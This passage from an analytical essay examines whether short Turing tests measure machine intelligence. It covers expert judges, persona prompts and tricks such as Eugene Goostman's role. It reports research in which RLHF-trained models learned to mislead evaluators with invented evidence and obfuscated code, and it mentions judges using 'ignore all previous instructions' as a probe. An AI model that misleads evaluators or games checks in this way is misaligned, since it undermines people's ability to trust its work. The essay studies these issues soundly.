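| 1 question in 10 | 67% | 84% | Over 99% |

In the fifteen-minute games, judges were right only 44 per cent of the time against LLaMa, far below 84 per cent, so LLaMa can't have been making mistakes these judges could recognise on one question in ten. Its mistakes may have been rare on the subjects the judges chose, in which case an hour would give them more chances to find one. Or it may have made many mistakes that the judges didn't notice, and they might still not notice them in an hour.

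The table leaves out machine faults that appear only late in a conversation, and these would make an hour-long test more valuable. But over an hour, human witnesses get tired, give shorter answers and forget what they said earlier, so a judge who treats every lapse as a sign of a machine may start to suspect the human.

The most direct way to measure the effect of time would be to randomly assign judges to games of different lengths against the same model. A cheaper design would use provisional verdicts, as the Finnish test did. Every game would last an hour, and after five, fifteen, thirty and sixty minutes judges would say which witness they thought was human. Experimenters could then see whether the same judges became more accurate or only more confident. Some judges should give only a final verdict, in case giving an early one makes people reluctant to change their minds.

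Such a trial would be possible but time-consuming. The 396 fifteen-minute games took about 200 hours of the judges' and witnesses' time, so the same number of hour-long games would take about 800. The organisers would also have to make sure that judges used the hour. The Finnish judges typically asked only five questions in games of 30 to 100 minutes, so the rules should set a minimum number of questions as well as a minimum time.

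## Do expert judges do better?

Better judges could probably catch machines that fooled the judges in recent trials, because the transcripts contain clues those judges missed. It is less clear that experts would be better judges. An expert may know the subject under discussion or know how AI systems fail, and researchers have tested the two kinds in very different ways.

### Psychiatrists and a paranoid program

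The classic study of subject experts used Parry, a program that Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford wrote to imitate a paranoid patient. Parry checked each sentence the interviewer typed for signs of hostility. For example, it treated "You belong in a hospital" as an attempt to control it and raised its anger and mistrust variables. A physical threat raised its fear variable. Parry then picked a ready-made reply from a list that matched these levels. If it recognised nothing in the sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the same topic or started a new one.

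Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971), in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid*, had eight psychiatrists each interview a real patient and Parry, a program that simulated paranoia, by teletype. The researchers didn't tell them that one patient might be a program. In their experience, judges who know this ask questions to catch the program rather than to diagnose the patient. The eight interviewers, and 33 other psychiatrists who read the transcripts, rated how paranoid each patient was. Of these 41 judges, 20 gave the real patient the higher score, 15 gave it to Parry, and 6 scored them equally.

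These psychiatrists were judging paranoia, and most had no reason to doubt that both patients were human. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid*, Colby and Hilf (1972) asked the question that matters in a Turing test, posting pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists and asking which patient was the program. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Since psychiatrists know patients but not computers, Colby and Hilf also sent the pairs to 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right, so both groups did about as well as chance.

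Parry's role helped it a great deal. In one interview, Parry answered a question with another question, and the psychiatrist called this evasiveness "pretty characteristic" of paranoia. Later, the psychiatrist asked whether the patient had been trying to avoid the underworld, and Parry replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed that this didn't answer the question, but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. Parry probably hadn't understood either question, but the psychiatrist could attribute both replies to the patient's condition. Three clinicians who tried early versions of Parry diagnosed brain damage instead, because its replies were so often irrelevant.

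A later experiment suggests the psychiatrists' verdicts were even less informative. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, made a version of Parry that chose its replies at random, regardless of what the interviewer had said. Of 69 psychiatrists who compared its transcripts with those of patients, only 34 identified the program. Parry's limited ability to follow a conversation apparently made no difference to whether it passed.

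The psychiatrists did notice that the random version's replies were strange. When Colby and Hilf asked them to rate particular symptoms, they gave those replies an average of 4.9 for bizarreness, against 2.4 for the patients' replies. They presumably attributed the strangeness to illness.

None of this shows how experts would do in a live test. The judges who knew that one patient was a program could only read transcripts, and the interviewers hadn't been told. Colby and Hilf themselves said in 1972 that Parry would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews. The verdicts also came from no more than eight pairs of interviews, so one unusual patient could have affected many verdicts.

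A machine posing as a chemist would get no such help from its role, because a chemist judging it would not expect a colleague to talk nonsense. But language models now know a lot of chemistry, so the judge might have to look for too much knowledge instead of too little. Jones and Bergen found that judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when they called a witness human for not knowing something. One judge explained that the witness didn't know something "that any AI should know". A chemist would be good at asking questions that few other chemists could answer, but this would not work against a model that had learned when to claim not to know.

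### What ordinary judges asked

Judges in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61 per cent of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent. They tested the witness's awareness of their situation, such as the weather, in 13 per cent, and knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. A single game could include several of these approaches.

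Judges were right most often when they passed over the popular questions and typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, or tried to override the model's instructions with a line like "ignore all previous instructions". Questions about the weather or human experiences tended to help least. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so answers about such experiences may be easy to imitate.

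This is encouraging for using AI experts as judges, since people who test language models for a living would quickly think of strange inputs and overrides. But few judges tried them, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the strategies or the judges' skill made the difference, because they didn't assign the strategies at random.

When judges explained their verdicts, they mentioned linguistic style most often (27 per cent), followed by how the conversation flowed (23 per cent). Many could only report a gut feeling. Some reasons depended on mistaken ideas about machines. Several judges thought ELIZA was human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic. An AI expert should know that a machine can be rude.

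### Why a survey can't replace recruited experts

After the games, Jones and Bergen asked participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer consistently predicted participants' accuracy in the five-minute or fifteen-minute games. People who merely feel well informed about AI therefore seem to have little advantage.

That is weaker evidence about specialists, because the participants were students and online workers, and probably very few of them tested AI systems professionally. If 14 of the 284 people in the five-minute studies were right 80 per cent of the time and the rest were right 45 per cent of the time, overall accuracy would still be below 47 per cent. The survey might not identify those 14 either, since someone who has read a few articles about language models can rate their own knowledge as highly as an engineer does.

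Frequent use doesn't teach people to tell a chatbot from a person either, because they already know they are talking to a chatbot. Participants couldn't learn this during the trial, since they got no feedback. Four games are also too few to identify who has a talent for judging. If all 284 people had guessed, about 18 would have been right in all four.

Knowing what it's like to be a student in San Diego does seem to have helped. The students' advantage over the online workers held for all but one of the strategies that Jones and Bergen compared, so it didn't come only from choosing better questions. Like the human witness, they were students in San Diego, which made them subject experts of a sort.

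Judges don't need expertise to spot a poor imitation. Following Turing's 1952 remark about excluding experts, Temtsin and colleagues barred people in the computer science and philosophy departments from their test of GPT-4-Turbo. With no time limit, 36 of the 37 judges still identified the machine. The researchers had instructed it to answer in formal language, in up to two sentences, which may have made it easy to spot. AI experts could hardly have done better, so a fair comparison between experts and ordinary judges needs a machine that ordinary judges often mistake for a human.

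### Experts who read finished articles

The best evidence that experience with AI helps comes from a study of people reading articles. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that when five frequent users judged whether each of 300 articles was written by a human or an AI, their majority verdict was wrong about only one.

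Taking a majority vote makes a good group of judges look even better. If five people were each right 90 per cent of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 99 per cent of the time, but a judge in a Turing test usually decides alone.

An article also gives a reader more to go on than a chat does. It has paragraphs, an argument and a consistent style, and someone who writes with a language model every day learns to recognise the words and constructions it uses most. A witness in a five-minute game typically sent only a few short messages, often full of slang, which left little room for stock phrases. A judge in a chat can ask questions, which a reader can't, but has to think of good ones within the time limit.

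In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked more than 3,800 people to judge short written answers to questions about stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. Each judge saw pairs of answers, one from a person and one from a language model, and had to pick out either the human answer or the AI answer. Judges who used chatbots more often were better at picking out the AI answer when the model was GPT-5. They had no advantage at picking out the human answer, or at either task when the model was GPT-4.

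The wording of the question also affected everyone else. Zhao and colleagues measured how well judges could tell the answers apart on a scale where zero means guessing. Against GPT-5, people scored 0.77 when looking for the AI and 0.27 when looking for the human. It apparently matters which of the two witnesses in Turing's game the judge is asked to name, even though identifying one also identifies the other. Before paying for experts, a tester could try asking ordinary judges to find the machine.

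### Language models as judges

Judges can fail to tell the human from the machine because the two don't differ, or because the judges overlook the differences. Zhao and colleagues call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. Recruiting experts can help only with failures of readout. One way to find out which failure has occurred is to test whether a computer can tell human from machine using the same text.

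Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, tested programs as judges on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. Each program read both conversations in a pair and chose which one had a human witness. The original human judges had been right in 55 per cent of these games. The table compares the human judges with the three best programs, and gives the results for games in which the machine had been given a persona.

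| Judge | All games | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPTZero | 89% | Much the same | Much the same |

GPTZero is a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models. It did best when it read only the witnesses' messages. But it was right only 59 per cent of the time about ELIZA, which doesn't write like a language model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified ELIZA every time.

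The human judges therefore made mistakes largely because they failed to recognise the evidence they had. The witnesses differed enough for a program to tell them apart nine times out of ten, even though the judges had asked mostly unhelpful questions. This is the strongest reason to think that a better judge could identify the machines that passed.

A human expert would not necessarily be that judge. GPTZero may rely on patterns too faint for a person to notice while chatting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rely more on what the witnesses say, as a person would, and the persona brought the accuracy of both below 60 per cent. They also came out after the models they were judging, so they may have had the advantage of learning from text those models had written. Older models were no use as judges. GPT-4 was right 48 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 only 40 per cent.

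Programs do less well as judges in the one small live test. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models in three-minute group chats of four. Everyone, including the models, then judged who was human. The people scored 72 per cent and the models 47 per cent. These models were fairly small, and newer ones might do better.

Thirteen of the 17 people worked or studied in computing, and they scored 73 per cent. Only four came from other fields, too few for a comparison. The scores are also hard to interpret, because Di Maio and colleagues say they counted an answer as correct only if the judge named every human in the room and nobody else, yet half of the participants whom people labelled human were machines.

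Anyone who runs a test with AI experts as judges should decide whether the judges may use a detector like GPTZero. If they may, the machine can lose because of its word statistics, however sensible its answers are. A developer would then have to disguise those statistics, which has even less to do with intelligence than making deliberate typing mistakes. A test meant to measure intelligence should probably ban detectors during the conversation and run one on the transcripts afterwards.

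### How many experts are enough

Experts are expensive, so a tester may want to hire only a few. Suppose ten experts each judge one game, and the machine passes if it fools at least three of them, which is Turing's 30 per cent. The machine will pass 62 per cent of the time if each expert has a 70 per cent chance of spotting it, and still 7 per cent of the time if each has a 90 per cent chance. The table gives the machine's chances of passing with larger panels and the same 30 per cent pass mark.

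| Chance that each expert spots the machine | 10 experts | 50 experts | 100 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 70% | 62% | 55% | 54% |
| 80% | 32% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 7% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A machine that experts usually catch has about a one in three chance of passing with a panel of ten experts, and a 6 per cent chance with a panel of fifty. Adding experts barely changes the result for a machine that they catch 70 per cent of the time, because that rate puts it exactly on the pass mark. A tester who doesn't want such a machine to pass needs a stricter mark.

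It takes more than ten verdicts to find out whether experts do better than guessing. If they are right 65 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 67 verdicts to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that they beat guessing, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If they are right 60 per cent of the time, the tester needs about 153. Sixty-seven computer scientists replied about Parry, so their result is reasonably good evidence that they couldn't do much better than chance with those transcripts. The 41 psychiatrists were too few, because even if psychiatrists could spot Parry 65 per cent of the time, 41 verdicts would have given only about an even chance of showing it.

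Ten experts could supply 67 verdicts by playing seven games each, but the result would then be mostly about those ten people.

### A trial that would answer the question

Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably tell people from AI. A trial could compare three groups of judges: people whose job is finding faults in language models, chemists, and adults who are neither. All the human witnesses would be chemists and the machine would pose as one, so that the chemist judges could use their knowledge of the field. Every judge would face the same model with the same persona prompt, have ten minutes per witness, and earn the same bonus for being right. The witnesses wouldn't know which kind of judge they were talking to.

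The trial would need about 170 games in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 65 per cent accuracy. Fifty judges per group playing four games each would provide 200, which leaves a little room because games played by the same judge aren't independent.

A fourth group would show whether people can learn the skill. These would be ordinary adults who had played twenty practice games and been told the answer after each one. Colby and Hilf suggested in 1972 that testers might identify expert judges by how well they tell things apart, and practice games would be a convenient way to do it. The best players would have to repeat their success in new games, since a few people will always do well by luck.

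Afterwards, each group would read and judge some of the other groups' conversations. If ordinary adults did well with the AI experts' conversations, the experts' skill would lie mainly in asking questions, and a tester could give any judge a list of good ones. If the AI experts did well with ordinary adults' conversations, their skill would lie in noticing clues. The Parry studies couldn't separate these skills, because the people who knew about the program weren't the ones asking the questions.

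If the AI experts were right 80 per cent of the time and ordinary adults only 50 per cent, a pass with ordinary judges would be poor evidence that the machine could pass the ten-minute expert version. If the experts did no better, there would be little point in paying for them, and people who want a harder test would have to find another way to make one.

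## Can a short test be passed by tricks that work only in the test?

A machine can game a short conversational test, and some very simple programs have done it. Gaming a test means raising the score without having the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a pupil can game an exam by memorising last year's answers if the teacher reuses the questions. The most extreme example in conversation is Block's lookup table. Nobody could build that, but a practical trick only has to work until the test ends.

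Whether something counts as gaming depends on what the tester wants to find out. Jones and Bergen see the Turing test largely as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. For that purpose, slang and typing mistakes are part of the skill. If the test is meant to show human-level intelligence, they are gaming, because they don't make the machine any better at, say, chemistry. A useful check is whether the trick would still work outside the test. Changing the subject whenever a question is hard would not work for an accountant, whose clients need answers.

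A developer can game a short test without meaning to. A developer who only wants people to like a chatbot may end up training it to impress judges who are in a hurry.

### Whimsical conversation

Joseph Weintraub's program won the first Loebner Prize in 1991 with "whimsical conversation" as its official topic. Five of the ten judges thought it was human. Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* shows how little the program could do. Like ELIZA, it picked out key words and repeated what the judge had typed with the pronouns swapped. When one judge ended a sentence with "aren't you?", the program replied with a garbled version ending in "aren't i?".

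A program whose topic was wine would have failed after a few nonsensical replies. But whimsical conversation is a style rather than a topic, so nonsense is acceptable in it, and if a reply happened to make sense, the judge could take it for wit. Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after the program that had passed for a paranoid patient. Weizenbaum had already mocked the PARRY experiment by announcing his own simulation of a patient who never responded, which he said could run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

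The judges mistook programs for humans eight times. Six of these mistakes involved programs whose roles excused bad answers, five with Weintraub's program and one with a program that played a seven-year-old. The other two involved a program that discussed relationship problems. No judge mistook a program for a human when it talked about Burgundy, dry martinis or small talk.

The rules made the trick hard to expose, because judges had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which the rules also forbade.

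The judges also had less time than planned. Faulty computers delayed the start by almost two hours, so the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven and used only two of the four human witnesses. A judge who suspected that the whimsy was empty had little chance to confirm it in seven minutes. Gigamonkeys gives the length as fourteen minutes, which seems to be the planned time rather than the actual one.

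Shieber thought an annual prize would keep producing programs like this. He imagined a prize for human flight in 1492, which a man wins by jumping with springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in time for the next year's contest, so twenty-five years later everyone is still building bigger springs. He had noticed a similar trend in yearly tests of language software, where entrants relied more and more on spotting key words.

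### The thirteen-year-old from Odesa

Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that the University of Reading announced as a winner in 2014, claimed to be a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa. One of its programmers, Vladimir Veselov, said a boy of that age is "not too old to know everything and not too young to know nothing". Eugene also supposedly spoke English as a foreign language, which excused its grammatical mistakes.

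Ten of the thirty judges (33 per cent) thought Eugene was human. If two of the ten had decided otherwise, it would have fallen short of the 30 per cent threshold that the organisers took from Turing's forecast. With so few judges, the result is compatible with a true rate between about 19 and 51 per cent. Each judge was also chatting with a real person at the same time, so Eugene got only part of the judge's attention.

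The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published his own conversation with Eugene later that month. He asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and Eugene said it couldn't choose right now and asked where he was from. When he asked how many legs a camel has, Eugene replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave a nearly identical answer about an ant. Comparing those two answers shows that something is wrong, but Aaronson needed four messages to get both, about as many as a typical judge sent each witness in a five-minute game.

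Marcus quotes a report that the 2012 version of Eugene used "ploys" such as changing the subject, asking questions and using humour. When Marcus asked Eugene whether it read *The New Yorker*, it replied that it had read so many books that it couldn't remember which. He thinks the evasions become obvious, and even irritating, once you understand how such a program works. That is probably true, but a judge has to understand this before the test ends.

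A rough calculation shows how much a role like Eugene's can help. Suppose a program can't answer half of the judge's questions. If every failure exposed it, it would survive four questions about 6 per cent of the time. If the judge blamed three failures in four on the boy's age or his English, it would survive them about 59 per cent of the time. With the same judge, its chance of surviving twenty questions would be 7 per cent, or lower if the judge grew suspicious after several evasions. Evasion of this kind therefore works much better in a short test than in a long one.

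Programmers had used such roles before. The program that won the Loebner Prize in 1998 claimed to be a fourteen-year-old girl stranded on a desert island, according to *Human-Computer Conversation*. CONVERSE, the 1997 winner, took more of the initiative. It produced strong opinions, prepared that morning, about a couple whom Bill Clinton had welcomed to the White House the night before the contest. Listening to these opinions left a judge less time to ask her own questions.

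### What the persona prompt changes

Two modern language models won more of their games when a prompt gave them a persona, even though such models can answer most questions a judge might ask and so might not seem to need a role that excuses ignorance. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its five-minute games with a persona prompt and 36 per cent without one. LLaMa won 56 per cent with it and 38 per cent without.

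The prompt's introverted, slangy nineteen-year-old suits a short test because a shy teenager who types a few words at a time gives the judge very little to examine and can shrug off a hard question without seeming odd. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a human would, rather than by showing how much they knew.

Even without the persona, GPT-4.5 had instructions to convince the judge that it was human, along with the information that it was taking part in a Turing test. Its prompt also included things a human witness would know, such as recent news, the pay for taking part and which psychology courses the university was offering. The persona prompt added a character, and the model's win rate doubled even though its knowledge of subjects such as physics stayed the same. The win rate therefore can't be mainly a measure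 of knowledge.

The persona may have raised the score from 36 to 73 per cent simply by removing a disadvantage, so the lower score isn't necessarily the fairer one. Without a persona, GPT-4o won 21 per cent of its games, slightly fewer than ELIZA, although it can do far more. Judges presumably recognised the polite, thorough manner of an AI assistant, which is no better a guide to intelligence than slang is.

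Jones and Bergen also argue that every program needs instructions, ELIZA included, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. A model with no prompt would lose for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. These are good reasons to say that GPT-4.5 really passed, but weaker reasons to credit it with everything it took to pass, because people worked out the strategy. Jones and Bergen chose the character after a pilot study with five prompts and seven models. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like" than to do it.

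Marcus sees GPT-4.5's slangy introvert persona as much the same trick as Eugene's Ukrainian boy. He adds that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona, which is true of GPT-4o but not of GPT-4.5. His comparison with Eugene also misses a difference. Eugene had almost no ability beyond playing its role, and the boy's age hid the fact that it couldn't answer the questions. GPT-4.5 could answer them and even discuss physics, but its persona mostly hid this ability, and the test gave it no credit for it.

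### Can a trick beat a real person?

Jones and Bergen argue more generally that a machine can't pass a three-party test on tricks alone, though they accept that it might fail for superficial reasons. The judge compares the machine with a real person in every game, so a machine that wins half its games must seem more human than half its human opponents.

The results partly support them. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa had the same persona prompt, but GPT-4.5's win rate was 17 percentage points higher, so the model matters too. In Rahimov and colleagues' enhanced test, a different persona prompt raised the win rate of the tiny Llama 3.2 1B from 7 to 29 per cent. That was still far below 50 per cent, apparently because a weak model can't sustain the persona.

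But comparing the machine directly with a human removes only some of the advantage a trick can give. It cancels out a judge's generosity, but the machine can still gain by doing something the human isn't doing. Similarly, interviewers can compare two job candidates directly, but the comparison isn't fair if a friend has told one of them what the interviewers like to hear.

Nobody had tried out several characters on earlier judges and told the human witnesses which one worked best. Jones and Bergen admit that people might have matched the model if they too had played an introverted nineteen-year-old and used slang. They also think the test measures how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human, and a good script can help with that.

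The student games provide a rough check on whether the persona worked mainly by sounding younger and more casual than the human witness. If it did, it should have helped less against students, who already resembled the character, than against the online workers, who were on average about twice the character's age.

| | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% |
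| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% |
| Gain from the persona | 41.5 points | 33.4 points |

The persona helped both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa slightly more against students than against online workers. LLaMa gained 19.0 points against students and 17.6 against online workers. The persona's advantage therefore probably isn't just due to seeming young. This comparison still can't replace a test in which the humans are coached, because the students were also the judges in their own games, and people who resemble the persona may not know that acting like it helps them win.

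Experimenters could settle the question by giving half of the human witnesses the same instructions as the machine and leaving the other half uncoached. With about 70 games in each half, they would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the machine's win rate from 73 per cent against uncoached humans to 50 per cent against coached ones. Such a fall would show that coaching accounted for the machine's lead over people, though the machine would still have matched them. If its win rate against coached humans fell well below 50 per cent, critics could say that it had passed only because of its better instructions.

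### Training for quick approval

Playing a shy teenager doesn't help a machine when expert judges mark the quality of its answers, but it can still game the test by giving answers that look right to someone who has only a few minutes to check them. The usual way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, may encourage this. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one rates highly. If people tend to approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to give that kind of answer more often.

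Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of this kind of reading had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

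The evaluators judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. They approved of the models' answers more often after the training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The last two columns show how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the ratings | Time limit | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
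|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from a public chatbot website | 3 minutes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 10 minutes | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The faults had become harder to find, even for evaluators who were trying. They earned more for correct verdicts, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, 558 seconds on average against 540. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. On the programming task, it wrote code so tangled that the programmers had to rely on their own tests. They typically wrote a few simple ones, and the faulty programs often passed them all.

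This experiment closely resembles a ten-minute test with expert judges. The students knew the subject, had ten minutes and had a reason to be right, yet they accepted nearly half of the faulty programs. Unlike judges in a conversation, they couldn't ask the model to explain itself. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so they can't say how much it contributed to the errors. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of people with no time limit, which suggests that more time would have helped.

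These results show that this kind of gaming can arise without anyone planning it, because Wen and colleagues never told the models to mislead anyone. When they trained a model on whether its answers were correct, it misled evaluators far less often. The results are two years old and come from models that were small even then, with about seven billion parameters, so they don't show how often today's models mislead people.

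### The Llama 4 ranking

The votes in the second row of the table came from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Like a Turing test, it relies on quick verdicts from people who can ask anything, although voters know that both replies come from machines. Developers care a great deal about its ranking. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its new Llama 4 model that it had tuned for conversation, but it released a different version, so anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its rank didn't get the model that had earned it.

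That month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported an audit of the site covering two million votes. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. A few large companies could do this and publish only the score they liked best. Developers often have several versions before a release, and the audit doesn't show how the 27 differed. But even if all the versions are equally good, the highest of 27 scores is likely to be too high, because each score depends partly on luck.

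Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. Their paper also gives inconsistent figures for the effect in simulations, 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from twenty in another, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on those figures.

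The same thing could happen in a Turing test. In the 200-game test set out earlier, if judges correctly identify a machine in 60 per cent of games on average, it has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. If a developer entered 27 such machines against different judges and reported only the best result, the chance of at least one pass would be 75 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for three machines.

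Developers can also prepare for the questions that people tend to ask on Arena. About 7 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data, then compared each with a rival on 500 prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against the rival on Arena prompts | Score on a general knowledge exam |
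|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The wins more than doubled while the exam score stayed about the same. Some of this improvement may be real, since answering the questions people ask is a useful skill. But someone who took the ranking as a measure of general ability would have thought the third model was much more capable than the first. A short conversational test has the same weakness if most judges make small talk, because a developer can train a model on small talk.

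### What it costs to stop the tricks

Each of these tricks has at least one remedy, but the remedies make a test more expensive or change what it measures.

| Safeguard | What it prevents or reveals | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let judges type anything, including gibberish | Evasion | May expose a machine for reasons unrelated to intelligence |
| Require every witness to be, or pose as, an educated adult | Roles that excuse ignorance | Rules out some perfectly good imitations of people |
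| Give the human witnesses the machine's instructions | An advantage from better coaching | The humans have to act, and some will do it badly |
| Give a much weaker model the same persona prompt | How much of the score the persona can earn by itself | Extra games |
| Include new questions with answers that can be checked | Evasion and rehearsed small talk | Experts must write fresh questions, which take up part of the ten minutes |
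| Check the answers afterwards without a time limit | Answers that only sound right | Many hours of expert work |
| Register every version in advance and publish every score | Reporting only the luckiest result | Developers may refuse to take part |
| Test the version that the public can use | A special entry | The result may expire when the developer updates the model |

Singh and colleagues recommend the rule about publishing every score, along with a limit on private versions, such as three at a time. If the chosen version has to pass again with new judges, a developer who has tried dozens in private can't benefit from a lucky score. For the test set out earlier, the retest would take another 200 games, or about 67 hours of the judges' time. An expert who checked the answers slowly, spending half an hour on each transcript, would need 100 hours for 200 games and might still miss some of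 the faults that Wen and colleagues describe.

Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders look for evasions, but it also helps developers prepare the next machine. Jones and Bergen released every conversation from their trials, more than 1,400 games, so anyone can now learn what judges ask and which answers they believe. A tester who publishes everything should therefore recruit judges who will ask different questions in the next test.

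Harder questions can also hurt the human witnesses. In 1991, Cynthia Clay answered questions about Shakespeare so well that three judges took her for a computer, at least one of them on the grounds that no human could know that much. Modern judges make a similar assumption when they decide a witness is human because the witness doesn't know something. As long as the judge's task is to find the human, a rule that rewards knowledge may lead judges to mistake people for machines.

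A tester who cares mainly about the quality of the answers can avoid this problem by having experts compare unlabelled answers, as the physicist did earlier. Pretending to be thirteen would then be a disadvantage. The machine could still win with answers that only sounded right, so the experts would need enough time to check them, probably more than ten minutes.

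## Does passing a short chat predict ability at longer work?

Two language models can do equally well in a short chat but differ greatly at work that takes a person several hours. Calling a machine human-level suggests that it can do much besides chat, so a ten-minute conversation supports that label only if machines with the same chat score have roughly the same abilities elsewhere.

### Similar scores, a year apart

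In the fifteen-minute trial, Jones and Bergen gave the same persona prompt to GPT-5 and to LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Meta released about a year before GPT-5. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent. With about 150 games each, the true difference could be anything from 7 points in LLaMa's favour to 15 points in GPT-5's, so the trial gives little reason to think either is the better imitator.

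Comparing them at longer work requires a different measure. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as how long people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In a January update, METR (2026) put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes.

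The update has no figure for LLaMa. The closest substitute is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had a horizon of about five minutes. LLaMa would have needed a horizon some forty times as long to match GPT-5, which is hard to believe of a model released only two months after GPT-4o.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's January suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than twenty hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can and averaging the successful times. It estimates the length of some tasks because it has no reliable human times for them. Each model tries each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

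METR then fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of completing it is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ). Here *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, because the chance is one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope β controls how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer.

METR (2026) reported in March that the curves predicted unseen results best when every model had the same slope. The table below also uses one slope, 0.6, to show what the January horizons would mean for GPT-4 and GPT-5. That is roughly the slope implied by METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model.

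| Time the task takes a person | GPT-4 (horizon 3.5 minutes) | GPT-5 (horizon 214 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 68% | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 35% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 11% | 59% |
| 8 hours | 5% | 38% |

A model with a long horizon may still be unreliable. On the same assumptions, GPT-5 would achieve an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 21 minutes. Success also depends on more than a task's length. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

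The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model works before it stops. According to METR, AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

### What GPT-4's chat score left out

GPT-4's success in a short chat was a poor guide to its ability at longer work. In the five-minute two-party trial of 2024, lay judges called it human 54 per cent of the time, but it would have failed about two-thirds of the METR-style tasks that take a person ten minutes.

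| Model | Result in a short chat | METR horizon, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Called human 54% of the time, two-party | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
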